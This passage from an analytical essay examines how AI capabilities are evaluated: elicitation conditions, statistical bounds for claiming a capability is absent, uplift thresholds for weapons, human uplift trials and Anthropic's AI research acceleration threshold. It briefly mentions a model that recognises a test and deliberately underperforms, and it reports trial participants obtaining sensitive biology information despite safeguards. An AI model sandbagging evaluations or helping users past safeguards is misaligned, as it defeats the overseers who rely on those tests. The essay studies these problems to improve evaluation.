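To measure a disposition, then, evaluators must first propose which features of the situation affect the behaviour. They must measure those features independently of the model's performance, since otherwise "difficult" would just mean "whatever this model gets wrong". They must also vary the features systematically and map how the probability of the behaviour changes.

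For arithmetic, the features might be the number of steps in a problem, the length of its numbers and the amount of carrying. Anyone can count these before testing a model. Evaluators could report, for example, the largest number of steps at which the model nearly always succeeds.

An average score on a benchmark meets none of these requirements. Voudouris and colleagues compare scoring a model at 62.5 percent on MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems, to measuring the temperature of a cup of tea without any theory of heat. Someone gathers eight makeshift indicators, including tubes of unknown liquid, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands, and dips each in the tea. Five react, so the tea's temperature is recorded as 62.5 percent. Hotter tea would tend to score higher, but the score depends on which indicators were used, and it cannot measure anything hot enough to set off all eight.

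Averages also hide differences that matter for safety. One model might score 62.5 percent by solving every problem of up to six steps and none that are longer, while another scores the same by solving 62.5 percent of the problems at every length. Only the second could help someone with a twenty-step problem.

Voudouris and colleagues admit that their approach lacks a theory of what makes tasks hard for AI models. For cyberattacks, they suggest the complexity of the chain of exploits, the novelty of the vulnerability and the specialist knowledge required, but nobody yet knows whether these are the right features. This weakens the approach in its most promising use, which is estimating capabilities too dangerous to test directly. Evaluators cannot ask a model to make a working virus, so Voudouris and colleagues would measure it on harmless tasks with a similar structure and extrapolate, as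 engineers estimate a material's strength without breaking it. Engineers have well-tested theories for this, but without a theory of task difficulty, results on harmless tasks support little more than a guess about dangerous ones.

Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that even a plain average of a model's scores on benchmark questions relies on a theory. Averaging treats all questions as equally informative and all errors as random. But a model's errors often depend on a question's wording, and benchmarks usually word each question only once, so a hard question can be difficult to tell apart from an awkwardly worded one.

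Jo and Wilson gave seven open-source models eight kinds of task, with many rewordings, and interpreted the same answers using different theories. In one theory, recommending films required social reasoning, so poor recommendations lowered a model's estimated social reasoning. Another theory allowed that poor recommendations could also come from a lack of general knowledge about the world, and it produced much higher estimates of social reasoning.

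They don't claim that either theory is correct. They ask evaluators to state what a higher score is supposed to mean and which conditions they held fixed, and to check where possible whether their conclusions hold under another theory. Some researchers would reply that benchmarks are engineering tools, useful for quick comparisons even if nobody knows exactly what they measure. That is a good reason to use a benchmark to choose between two versions of a model, but a poor reason to use one to decide whether a model is safe to release.

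### Why elicitation belongs in the definition

Both accounts define a capability by what a model would do under certain conditions, so whether a model has a capability depends on which conditions count. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the mathematical function that takes a list of tokens and scores each possible next token. They treat the prompt, the tools and the method of choosing among the scored tokens as background conditions, which evaluators can vary to find the best performance.

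Whether a system has a capability also depends on what we count as part of the system. If a filter blocks all of a model's hate speech, the model can still produce hate speech, but the product that combines the model and the filter cannot. Voudouris and colleagues compare the filtered model to a fragile glass in a protective box. For similar reasons, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) say in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* that an evaluation has to specify the form of access, the tools and the limits on tokens or queries, among other things.

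A model's test score can depend heavily on how many tokens it is allowed to use. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models much larger token budgets than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens increased the share that models solved by about 12 percentage points on average. The gain was similar on FrontierMath when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million, though with only 12 problems, that means about one and a half more solved. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering, going beyond the usual budget made almost no difference. In a set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so the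 most they could do remains unknown.

The number of attempts matters too. McFadyen and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any submitted answer was right. When they counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most of the tests. A student who hands in twenty answers, one of them correct, has not shown that she knows which is correct, but a hacker who tries twenty exploits may need only one to work and usually finds out quickly which one did. Such feedback can also improve performance. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra submissions added 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was correct, and 9 when they were not.

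Extra training is the hardest condition to set a limit on. Harding and Sharadin regard a model that has been fine-tuned, or trained further, as a new model. However, if it succeeds after very little fine-tuning, they take this as evidence that the original model already had the ability. There is no sharp line between bringing out an ability and teaching one, and if evaluators allowed unlimited training, they would credit models with almost anything a network of that size could learn. Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring how hard a capability is to bring out by how much computing the fine-tuning requires.

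Another way to set the limit is by the resources of the people who might misuse the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's policy, which allows for fine-tuning and tools and says that the effort should reflect the resources of the actors in its threat models. The assessment credits the company for this but notes that it could say more about what those resources are.

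The claim "This model can find and exploit software flaws" is incomplete unless whoever makes it specifies the model's tools, budget, number of attempts and training. Two laboratories can disagree about whether a model has a capability simply because they assume different conditions.

### Claiming that a capability is absent

If evaluators fix the conditions, run 300 trials and see no successes, the model's true success rate may still be above zero.

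If a model succeeds on any one trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance that it fails all n of them is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To find a 95 percent upper bound on p, evaluators look for the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent. Solving (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>.

If a model fails every one of 59 trials, the upper bound on its success rate is about 5 percent, and if it fails every one of 300, the bound is about 1 percent. If the true rate were higher than the bound, there would be less than a 5 percent chance of seeing no successes. Medical researchers approximate the bound as 3/n, where n is the number of trials, and call this the rule of three. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (2007), reviewers who read that a drug had no serious side effects should ask how many patients took part, for how long, and how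 thoroughly researchers looked for side effects.

A low success rate per attempt may offer little protection against someone who can keep trying. At a rate of 1 percent, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 percent. The table shows the same calculation for tests of different sizes, assuming the true rate equals the upper bound.

| Trials with no success | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
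|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 99% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

The number of trials needed depends on how low a rate of harmful responses would still be dangerous. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) argues against dismissing tests that find no harmful responses. If the concern is a harmful response to one in every hundred requests, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of missing it below 5 percent, and seven of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed have at least that many. A rate of one in a thousand requires 2,995 prompts, more than any of the eight sets contains.

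Published claims that a capability is absent do not always meet such standards. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that several widely cited evaluations had too little statistical power to support their negative findings at the thresholds their policy claims implied. They also propose corrections for testing many capabilities at once, since each test adds another chance of wrongly declaring a capability absent. With the simplest correction, evaluators testing for all nine capabilities on Shevlane and colleagues' list would need 517 failures on each, instead of 299, to get a bound of 1 percent.

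Evaluators may learn more from the same number of trials by measuring how close the model came to producing a behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each query would produce a harmful behaviour, and studied how the largest of these probabilities grew with the number of queries. This let them forecast behaviours across up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested.

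### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The formula treats trials as independent, but test prompts often come in families written from the same template, and a model that fails on one prompt is likely to fail on others in the same family. Kaur applies a standard correction for this dependence. If each family has 25 prompts and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, then 300 prompts carry about as much information as 88 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1 percent to over 3 percent. Similarly, an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run only one trial.

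It can even be unclear what counts as a trial. In its documentation for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that 4 out of 328 test prompts had led to a response worse than a standard refusal. But the evaluators had sampled five responses to each prompt, and Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were bad. As Kaur notes, users receive individual responses, and nobody can work out the rate of bad ones from what Anthropic published.

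The bound also applies only to the success rate under the elicitation that evaluators used. If their prompts were poor, 300 failures may be due to the prompts. Kaur recommends a positive control, which is a run of the same procedure on a model known to have the capability. If the procedure fails there too, its failure on the new model is no evidence that the new model lacks the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories often have such models but almost never report the results. A control helps less if the new model recognises the test and deliberately does badly, because its success rate may then be far lower in the test than in real use.

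A good procedure needs to separate dangerous models from acceptable ones. In Kaur's illustration, a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. A failed campaign therefore lowers the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85 percent of acceptable models, a failure would lower those odds by only a third.

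Running more trials cannot show whether the test uses the right task. Evaluators cannot have a model help to release a pathogen, so they use a proxy task such as a quiz or a harmless laboratory problem. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that failure on the proxy is evidence of safety only if the dangerous task requires success on it. For example, a model might fail a virology quiz when answering from memory but still help someone by finding a published method and explaining it. The bound on its quiz score would be correct but would not limit how much the model could help that person.

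A dangerous task may require a proxy task that is much easier. A model's failure on the proxy is then reassuring, but its success is weak evidence of danger. If a report gives only a score, readers have to guess whether the proxy was necessary for the harm, sufficient for it, or neither.

Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators might be able to justify the proxy assumption for misuse by people, if they understand the routes to harm as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to justify it for an AI system acting on its own, because the system might succeed by a route that no human would take. They want regulators to make developers publish and defend such assumptions, and to halt development if the defence is inadequate. Whether a halt is warranted depends on how much risk is acceptable, but a developer that claims a model lacks a capability should at least explain why the dangerous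 task requires the capability it tested.

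## What makes a capability dangerous

Good evidence that a model can do something does not settle whether the ability is dangerous, because the danger depends on who uses the model, what they could have done without it and how much harm they could cause with it. For example, an explanation of how viruses copy themselves adds nothing to what a virologist knows, and a student could find most of it in a library. Someone with a laboratory, bad intentions and no training might learn much more from it.

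### A sentence with blanks

One sentence can hold all of these conditions: model M, with given tools and safeguards, raises the probability that actors of type U cause harm of at least size H by at least δ over baseline B. In symbols,

P(harm ≥ H | U, M) − P(harm ≥ H | U, B) ≥ δ.

The left-hand side is the uplift, meaning how much the model adds to what the actors could do with some stated alternative. Two people who agree about everything a model can do may still disagree about whether it is dangerous, because they have filled in the blanks differently. (Whether such a sentence keeps what people ordinarily mean by "dangerous" is a further question.)

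Researchers who measure uplift often switch the safeguards off, since attackers may find a way around them. Their results describe the model without its safeguards, not the product that most people use. To call the product safe, a company must also know that its safeguards work and are running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its filters had not covered these contractor chats over about eleven months.

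Companies differ widely in which attackers their thresholds for dangerous capability cover. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, collected the thresholds that AI companies had published for cyberattacks. Amazon's threshold covers a moderately skilled attacker, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of the field. One of Microsoft's thresholds covers people of low to medium skill. Magic, a smaller developer, includes experts and asks whether the model cuts their costs at least tenfold. OpenAI names no attacker and describes only what the model can automate.

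The number of actors matters as well as their skill. Suppose 100 people are independently trying to cause a disaster, and a model raises each one's chance of success from 0.1 percent to 0.2 percent. Each person's uplift is a tenth of a percentage point, but the chance that at least one of them succeeds rises from 9.5 percent to 18.1 percent. An evaluator who reports uplift per person and a regulator who considers the whole group could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

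A definition of "dangerous capability" needs a cut-off for the size of the harm, and any cut-off excludes some harms. If only mass-casualty attacks count, a model that makes thousands of small frauds easier does not qualify as dangerous, however much the frauds cost in total. Shevlane and colleagues gave rough figures for extreme harm in 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, gives no figure for "catastrophic risk" and uses the phrase in its ordinary sense.

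Companies mostly describe the amount of uplift with adjectives. Amazon writes of "material" uplift, Microsoft of "meaningful" uplift and Google of "sufficient" uplift. Magic is unusual in giving a number, a factor of ten. Better experiments would not supply the missing numbers, because how much extra risk is too much depends on what people get in return and who bears the risk.

### Compared with what?

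Whether a model counts as dangerous can depend on the baseline, even if the model and the attackers stay the same. Suppose a group would have a 10 percent chance of carrying out a catastrophic attack with a new model, 9 percent with other companies' current models, and 2 percent with the tools available in 2023. The new model's uplift is 8 percentage points over the 2023 tools but only 1 point over its competitors. If a company's limit is 5 points of uplift, the model is dangerous by the first comparison and acceptable by the second.

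Comparing a model with its competitors can let acceptable risk creep upward. If each new model raises the group's chance of success 4 percentage points above the best earlier model, five releases take that chance from 2 percent to 22 percent, even though every release stays within the 5-point limit. The comparison can also leave nobody responsible. If three companies have equally capable models, withdrawing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each company can truthfully report an uplift close to zero even if the three together have made an attack far more likely.

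The case for the comparison is that a company deciding whether to release a model can affect only the difference its own model makes. If attackers would use a competitor's model instead, withholding this one prevents little harm and loses whatever good it would have done. Anthropic similarly argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.

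This argument depends on what competitors would do. Their models may have better safeguards, or competitors may release them sooner because the careful company released its own. Even where the argument works, it shows that withholding a model would achieve little, not that the model's capability is harmless. A fixed baseline is better for deciding whether a capability is dangerous. Competitors are relevant to the separate decision of what one company should do about it.

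Anthropic's policy partly separates these questions. Its February 2026 Risk Report distinguishes the "marginal" risk its systems add to that from other developers' systems from the "absolute" risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. The company has promised to acknowledge significant absolute risk even when its own contribution is small. If it relies heavily on the marginal comparison to justify going ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the board's members, must both approve the decision.

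A fixed baseline becomes harder to reproduce over time. Search engines now answer questions with AI, so researchers who want a group without it must block those answers. In a 2025 laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 people in the group without AI admitted to using it occasionally.

### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

Anthropic has one threshold for chemical and biological weapons that already exist and another for new ones. The table gives the details of each, as the policy stood in July 2026.

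| | Existing weapons | New weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| Amount of help | The model can "significantly help" | The model can stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds |
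| Baseline | None stated | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Harm | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Potential for events comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The threshold for existing weapons is less specific than the one for new weapons, because someone has to decide what counts as significant help and what to compare it with. Anthropic's February Risk Report refers to uplift well beyond what the public internet currently offers, which suggests a baseline, but that baseline shifts as the internet changes. The threshold for new weapons depends on a theory that a shortage of top experts stops people from making them.

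Both thresholds concern what a model could do for an attacker, whatever filters surround it. Safeguards come in at the next step. Once a model reaches the threshold for existing weapons, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using the product or stealing the model. This comes close to the full sentence with its blanks, safeguards included. A model can therefore have a dangerous capability while the company reasonably claims that the product adds little risk. (The policy's threshold for automated AI research works differently, since it concerns the pace of AI progress and names no attacker.)

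Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new weapons in May 2026. Under the earlier wording, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to obtain and use weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic's update notes said the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". In the system card published with Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic said the change clarified what it had always intended. It added that its past arguments that models fell short of the old threshold would also hold for the new one.

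Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) disagreed in *Claude Opus 4.8*, calling the new threshold "strictly harder" to pass and the change a weakening of the policy. He objected that help of any other kind no longer counts, and that Anthropic now assumes that a shortage of leading specialists is the only obstacle that matters. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, another critique of the same document, also says the change raises the threshold.

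The new threshold is easier to cross in one way and harder in another. The required harm has fallen from "far beyond" COVID-19 to comparable with it, so a model that replaced a leading specialist in making a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19 would cross the new threshold but not the old one. The required help, however, has grown from significant assistance to replacing a rare expert. A model that only let a capable team finish several years sooner might well have counted as significant help under the old wording, but it would not replace anybody.

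Speeding up capable teams is already a concern, since Anthropic said in the same system card that it was uncertain how much Claude Opus 4.8 might speed up weapons development by experts. Its statement that the old arguments still work may be true of past models, because their weak scientific judgement counts against their meeting either wording. But a future model that speeds up experts without replacing them could meet one wording and not the other, so the change is more than a "clarification".

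Anthropic has since treated its leading models as crossing the threshold for existing weapons but not the one for new weapons. It reached that verdict on Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and later found that Claude Opus 5.5 did not reach the new-weapons threshold either. Much of the evidence on new weapons comes from experts who work with a model and judge its scientific advice. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the exercises for that model may have involved fewer than ten experts, and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

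### From quizzes to trials with people

The easiest evidence to gather about biological weapons comes from tests of knowledge. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a question set that includes images, experts average 22 percent. Anthropic reports 47 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57 percent for the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. Longer automated tests have a model work through a design problem in many steps. Both kinds of test measure what the model can do without a human user, so they cannot measure uplift.

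Researchers need to compare people who have the model with people who don't. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the model alone, and people with the model. Testing the model alone shows whether people add anything to its answers or merely pass them on. The paper's main proposed measure is the performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it.

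Ratios are easy to compare across tasks, but they hide how likely success was to begin with. A rise from one in a million to five in a million gives the same ratio as a rise from 10 percent to 50 percent. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has made something newly possible. In a small trial, however, this result could easily be due to chance. When all ten people in a control group fail, the 95 percent upper bound on their true success rate is still about 26 percent.

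In one early company trial, described in Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it assessed. The trial's results contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4, according to Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*.

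Zhang and colleagues ran a broader study, entirely on computers. They used eight sets of biology tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer problems, each either with AI throughout or without it. People with AI could use several companies' models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from partway through, Claude Opus 4.

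The novices were about 4.2 times as accurate with AI as without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.6 to 6.9. On three of the four task sets with expert scores, they beat experts who had only the internet. That comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not using the models to their full potential. Nearly 90 percent of participants said they had little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the safeguards.

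Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a larger trial, run in a real laboratory, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Anthropic has said that it supported an extensive wet-lab trial (one in which people handle biological materials) without naming it, and it probably meant this one. The Frontier Model Forum, to which Anthropic belongs, helped fund the trial, and Hong and colleagues thank Anthropic employees for help with its design and operation.

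Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks that stand in for the stages of producing a virus. The materials were not dangerous to the public, and the models ran without their safety filters. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

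The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five without it (6.6 percent), and the difference was not statistically significant. On the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without, just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was significant, at 80 percent with AI and 63 percent without. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks, even when they did not finish.

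The models may still have helped, despite this result. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19 percent of people would complete the central tasks without AI and 40 percent with it. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In an analysis they added afterwards, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI slightly reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it.

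The contrast with the computer study is still large, even though novices in both studies used models of roughly the same generation. One common explanation is that novices may not notice when a model is wrong or know what to ask next. Another is tacit knowledge, the skill that people pick up by doing a thing or watching it done. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

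Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemistry needed to build a bomb. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gives them some support. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge, but more than half of the people without AI managed it. Anthropic also saw no evidence of uplift in its own laboratory study, described in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), and noted that everyone, including the internet-only group, had done surprisingly well.

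In the larger trial, participants had more trouble with a task that required the models to analyse genetic sequences and recommend materials, because the models often got these wrong. Better models could make fewer mistakes, so the modest uplift seen in summer 2025 is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

Both studies also made particular choices about models, baseline and participants. Participants could choose among several companies' models, and the researchers compared this with using an internet from which they had tried to exclude AI. The results therefore estimate what the AI models of the time collectively added, and cannot show what one company's model added to its competitors'. The participants were volunteers with no wish to hurt anyone. Neither study measured the probability of harm. In the laboratory trial, for instance, participants did not have to obtain materials,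 set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project.

### The "zone of ambiguity"

When Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, it described biological risk as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests was not enough to argue strongly that the risk was high, and the wet-lab trial had not settled the question.

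The quick tests use proxy tasks that are much easier than making a weapon, so a model's failure is reassuring, but its success is only weak evidence of danger. Harder quizzes would only postpone this problem, because they also leave out the attacker.

Trials with people could provide the missing evidence, but they are slow. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. As Anthropic observed, more powerful models are available by the time such studies are complete. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to learn how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then using that relationship to predict the uplift of new models. This would be much faster, but it needs far more trials than anyone has run, and the gap between the results of the computer study and the laboratory trial suggests that the relationship varies by type of task.

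Anthropic, like several other companies in 2025, responded to the uncertainty by taking precautions, and it described its stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 as precautionary. This is sensible when the safeguards are affordable, as Anthropic says these were, but it leaves the public less informed. Anthropic found that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for getting other companies and governments to act. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, it also wrote that it may analyse whether a model has crossed a threshold in less detail once the necessary safeguards are in place. When Anthropic says it treats a model as able to help with existing weapons, it is describing this kind of precaution.

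Precaution gets harder as safeguards become more expensive. For new weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry protect its models well enough to resist well-funded attackers, and it has warned that one company may be unable to put some of the strongest safeguards in place alone. A company facing these demands has a strong reason to want a definite answer about whether its model has crossed the threshold, but it also benefits financially if the answer is no.

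## How a threshold's wording decides the result: automated AI research

In October 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research itself. Anthropic worries that if AI development becomes very fast, every other dangerous capability could arrive before anyone has prepared for it. It revised the threshold's definition four times in the next 21 months, and in November 2026 it announced that it had met the threshold. Readers can see how much this result depended on the definition, because the company logged its revisions and an outside evaluator spent eleven weeks studying how fast Anthropic's models were improving.

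### From one researcher's job to the pace of progress

Anthropic's original 2023 policy had a threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation", which roughly means that a model can keep itself running and spread without human help. In 2024 Anthropic decided that such abilities, at the level it first had in mind, did not need stronger safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that only prompts further testing. It also added a threshold for AI research, which covered both doing all the work of an entry-level researcher and causing "dramatic acceleration" in AI development. In March 2025 Anthropic split this threshold into two levels, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5. Automating an entry-level researcher's work had called for the strictest security before the split, but afterwards only dramatic acceleration did.

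An evaluator can test fairly directly whether a model can do a junior researcher's work by giving it the tasks that junior researchers do. Dramatic acceleration is harder to test for because it happens to a company or an industry over a year. The 2025 policy defined it by growth in effective training compute, which is the amount of computing used to train a model multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. The threshold would be met if, in one year, the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew, or Anthropic projected that it would grow, by as much as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024.

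By early 2026 even the junior researcher threshold had become hard to apply. On 10 February Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 fell below it, but wrote that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than the company would have liked. As a precaution, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much as its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

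Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy and dropped the level for junior researchers, so nobody had to decide any longer whether a model could do a junior researcher's job. The new threshold concerned AI that could fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams or dramatically accelerate it, which meant enough to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The new policy still said that developers should argue that their models will not carry out sabotage, but under a separate threshold for AI systems that a company relies on heavily.

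METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but did not think Anthropic had shown this. Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before fully automating it. Anthropic had also relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing response as negative when summarising the answers.

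Readers of the new policy had noticed that AI doubling the rate of progress could mean either that models improve twice as fast or that researchers get twice as much done. In April 2026 Anthropic specified that it meant progress in the models' aggregate capabilities. It said on its website that this did not significantly change the substance of the policy, while its changelog for the same revision mentions "some substantive changes".

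Anthropic revised the definition again in July 2026. It now considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is dramatic acceleration, which has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate it would otherwise expect, and also at double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.
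- It is plausible that this doubling is substantially due to the automation of research, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

The July revision settled a case that people had raised in discussion. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its usual pace because good ideas were running out, but AI kept it at the usual pace. AI would have doubled the rate of progress compared with a world without it, but anyone watching the models would see no change in pace. Anthropic decided this would not count, because there would be a strong argument that the pace would hold steady rather than take off. It said the threshold is meant to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing speed, and that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

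Anthropic's reason is good if the aim is to notice a take-off. But this kind of threshold no longer describes a capability of the model itself. The same model might double the pace of progress at a company with plenty of chips for experiments and barely change it at a company with few. A company short of chips could therefore stay below the threshold until the shortage ended, even though its model had the ability all along.

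### Why double means 81 and not 18

Anthropic explains "double the rate of progress" with an example. If a company triples both its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms in a normal year, its effective scale-up is 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, so that year's scale-up has to be 9 × 9 = 81.

Suppose instead that AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress but does nothing for the supply of chips. Algorithms then improve by 3 × 3 = 9 in a year while compute still grows by 3, which gives 27. To compare this with the baseline, one can ask how many normal years it would have taken:

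ln 27 ÷ ln 9 = 1.5.

Doubling algorithmic progress therefore makes overall progress only one and a half times as fast. Reaching 81 without extra compute would require algorithms to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one.

| Growth in compute | Gain in algorithmic efficiency | Effective scale-up in a year | Rate compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3× | 9× | 1 |
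| 3× | 9× | 27× | 1.5 |
| 3× | 27× | 81× | 2 |
| 9× | 9× | 81× | 2 |

The result depends on how much of normal progress comes from algorithms. If their share is s, they have to improve 1 + 1/s times as fast as usual to double the overall rate of progress. That is three times as fast if algorithms account for half of progress, as in the table, and 2.5 times if they account for two thirds. Cotra (2026) arrives at the same range, about 2.5 to 3, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

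Researchers would have to speed up by much more than that, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. In that model, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times as much labour. Giving labour a slightly larger weight, 0.55 instead of 0.5, lowers the figure to about seven times.

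The April clarification therefore raised the threshold considerably for anyone who had read the policy as referring to productivity. On that reading, Anthropic would have met the threshold once its researchers became twice as productive. In Cotra's model with an even split, doubling their productivity speeds up overall progress by only about 21 percent.

That spring, Anthropic seemed to claim that AI had made its staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that outsiders couldn't tell what the company meant or how firmly it believed the claim, and that almost nothing about the underlying survey was public. If the threshold concerned productivity, a fourfold gain, taken at face value, would be twice what it required. In Cotra's model, the same gain doubles algorithmic progress (the 27× row of the table), which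 falls well short of a threshold about capabilities.

Experiments on productivity have the same limitation. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This figure is close to two, but it comes from one task, compares two AI models instead of comparing AI with no AI, and measures people's speed, not the pace at which models improve.

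Readers may confuse these ideas even when a term is carefully defined. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a study of expert forecasts of such a speed-up, defined a "3X acceleration" in terms of effective compute. The researchers worked on the wording with other specialists, but participants' written explanations suggested that some had still understood it differently.

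### METR's estimate

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the main outside evidence on whether progress at Anthropic has doubled. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from the company. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that the team did not try out unreleased models.

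METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

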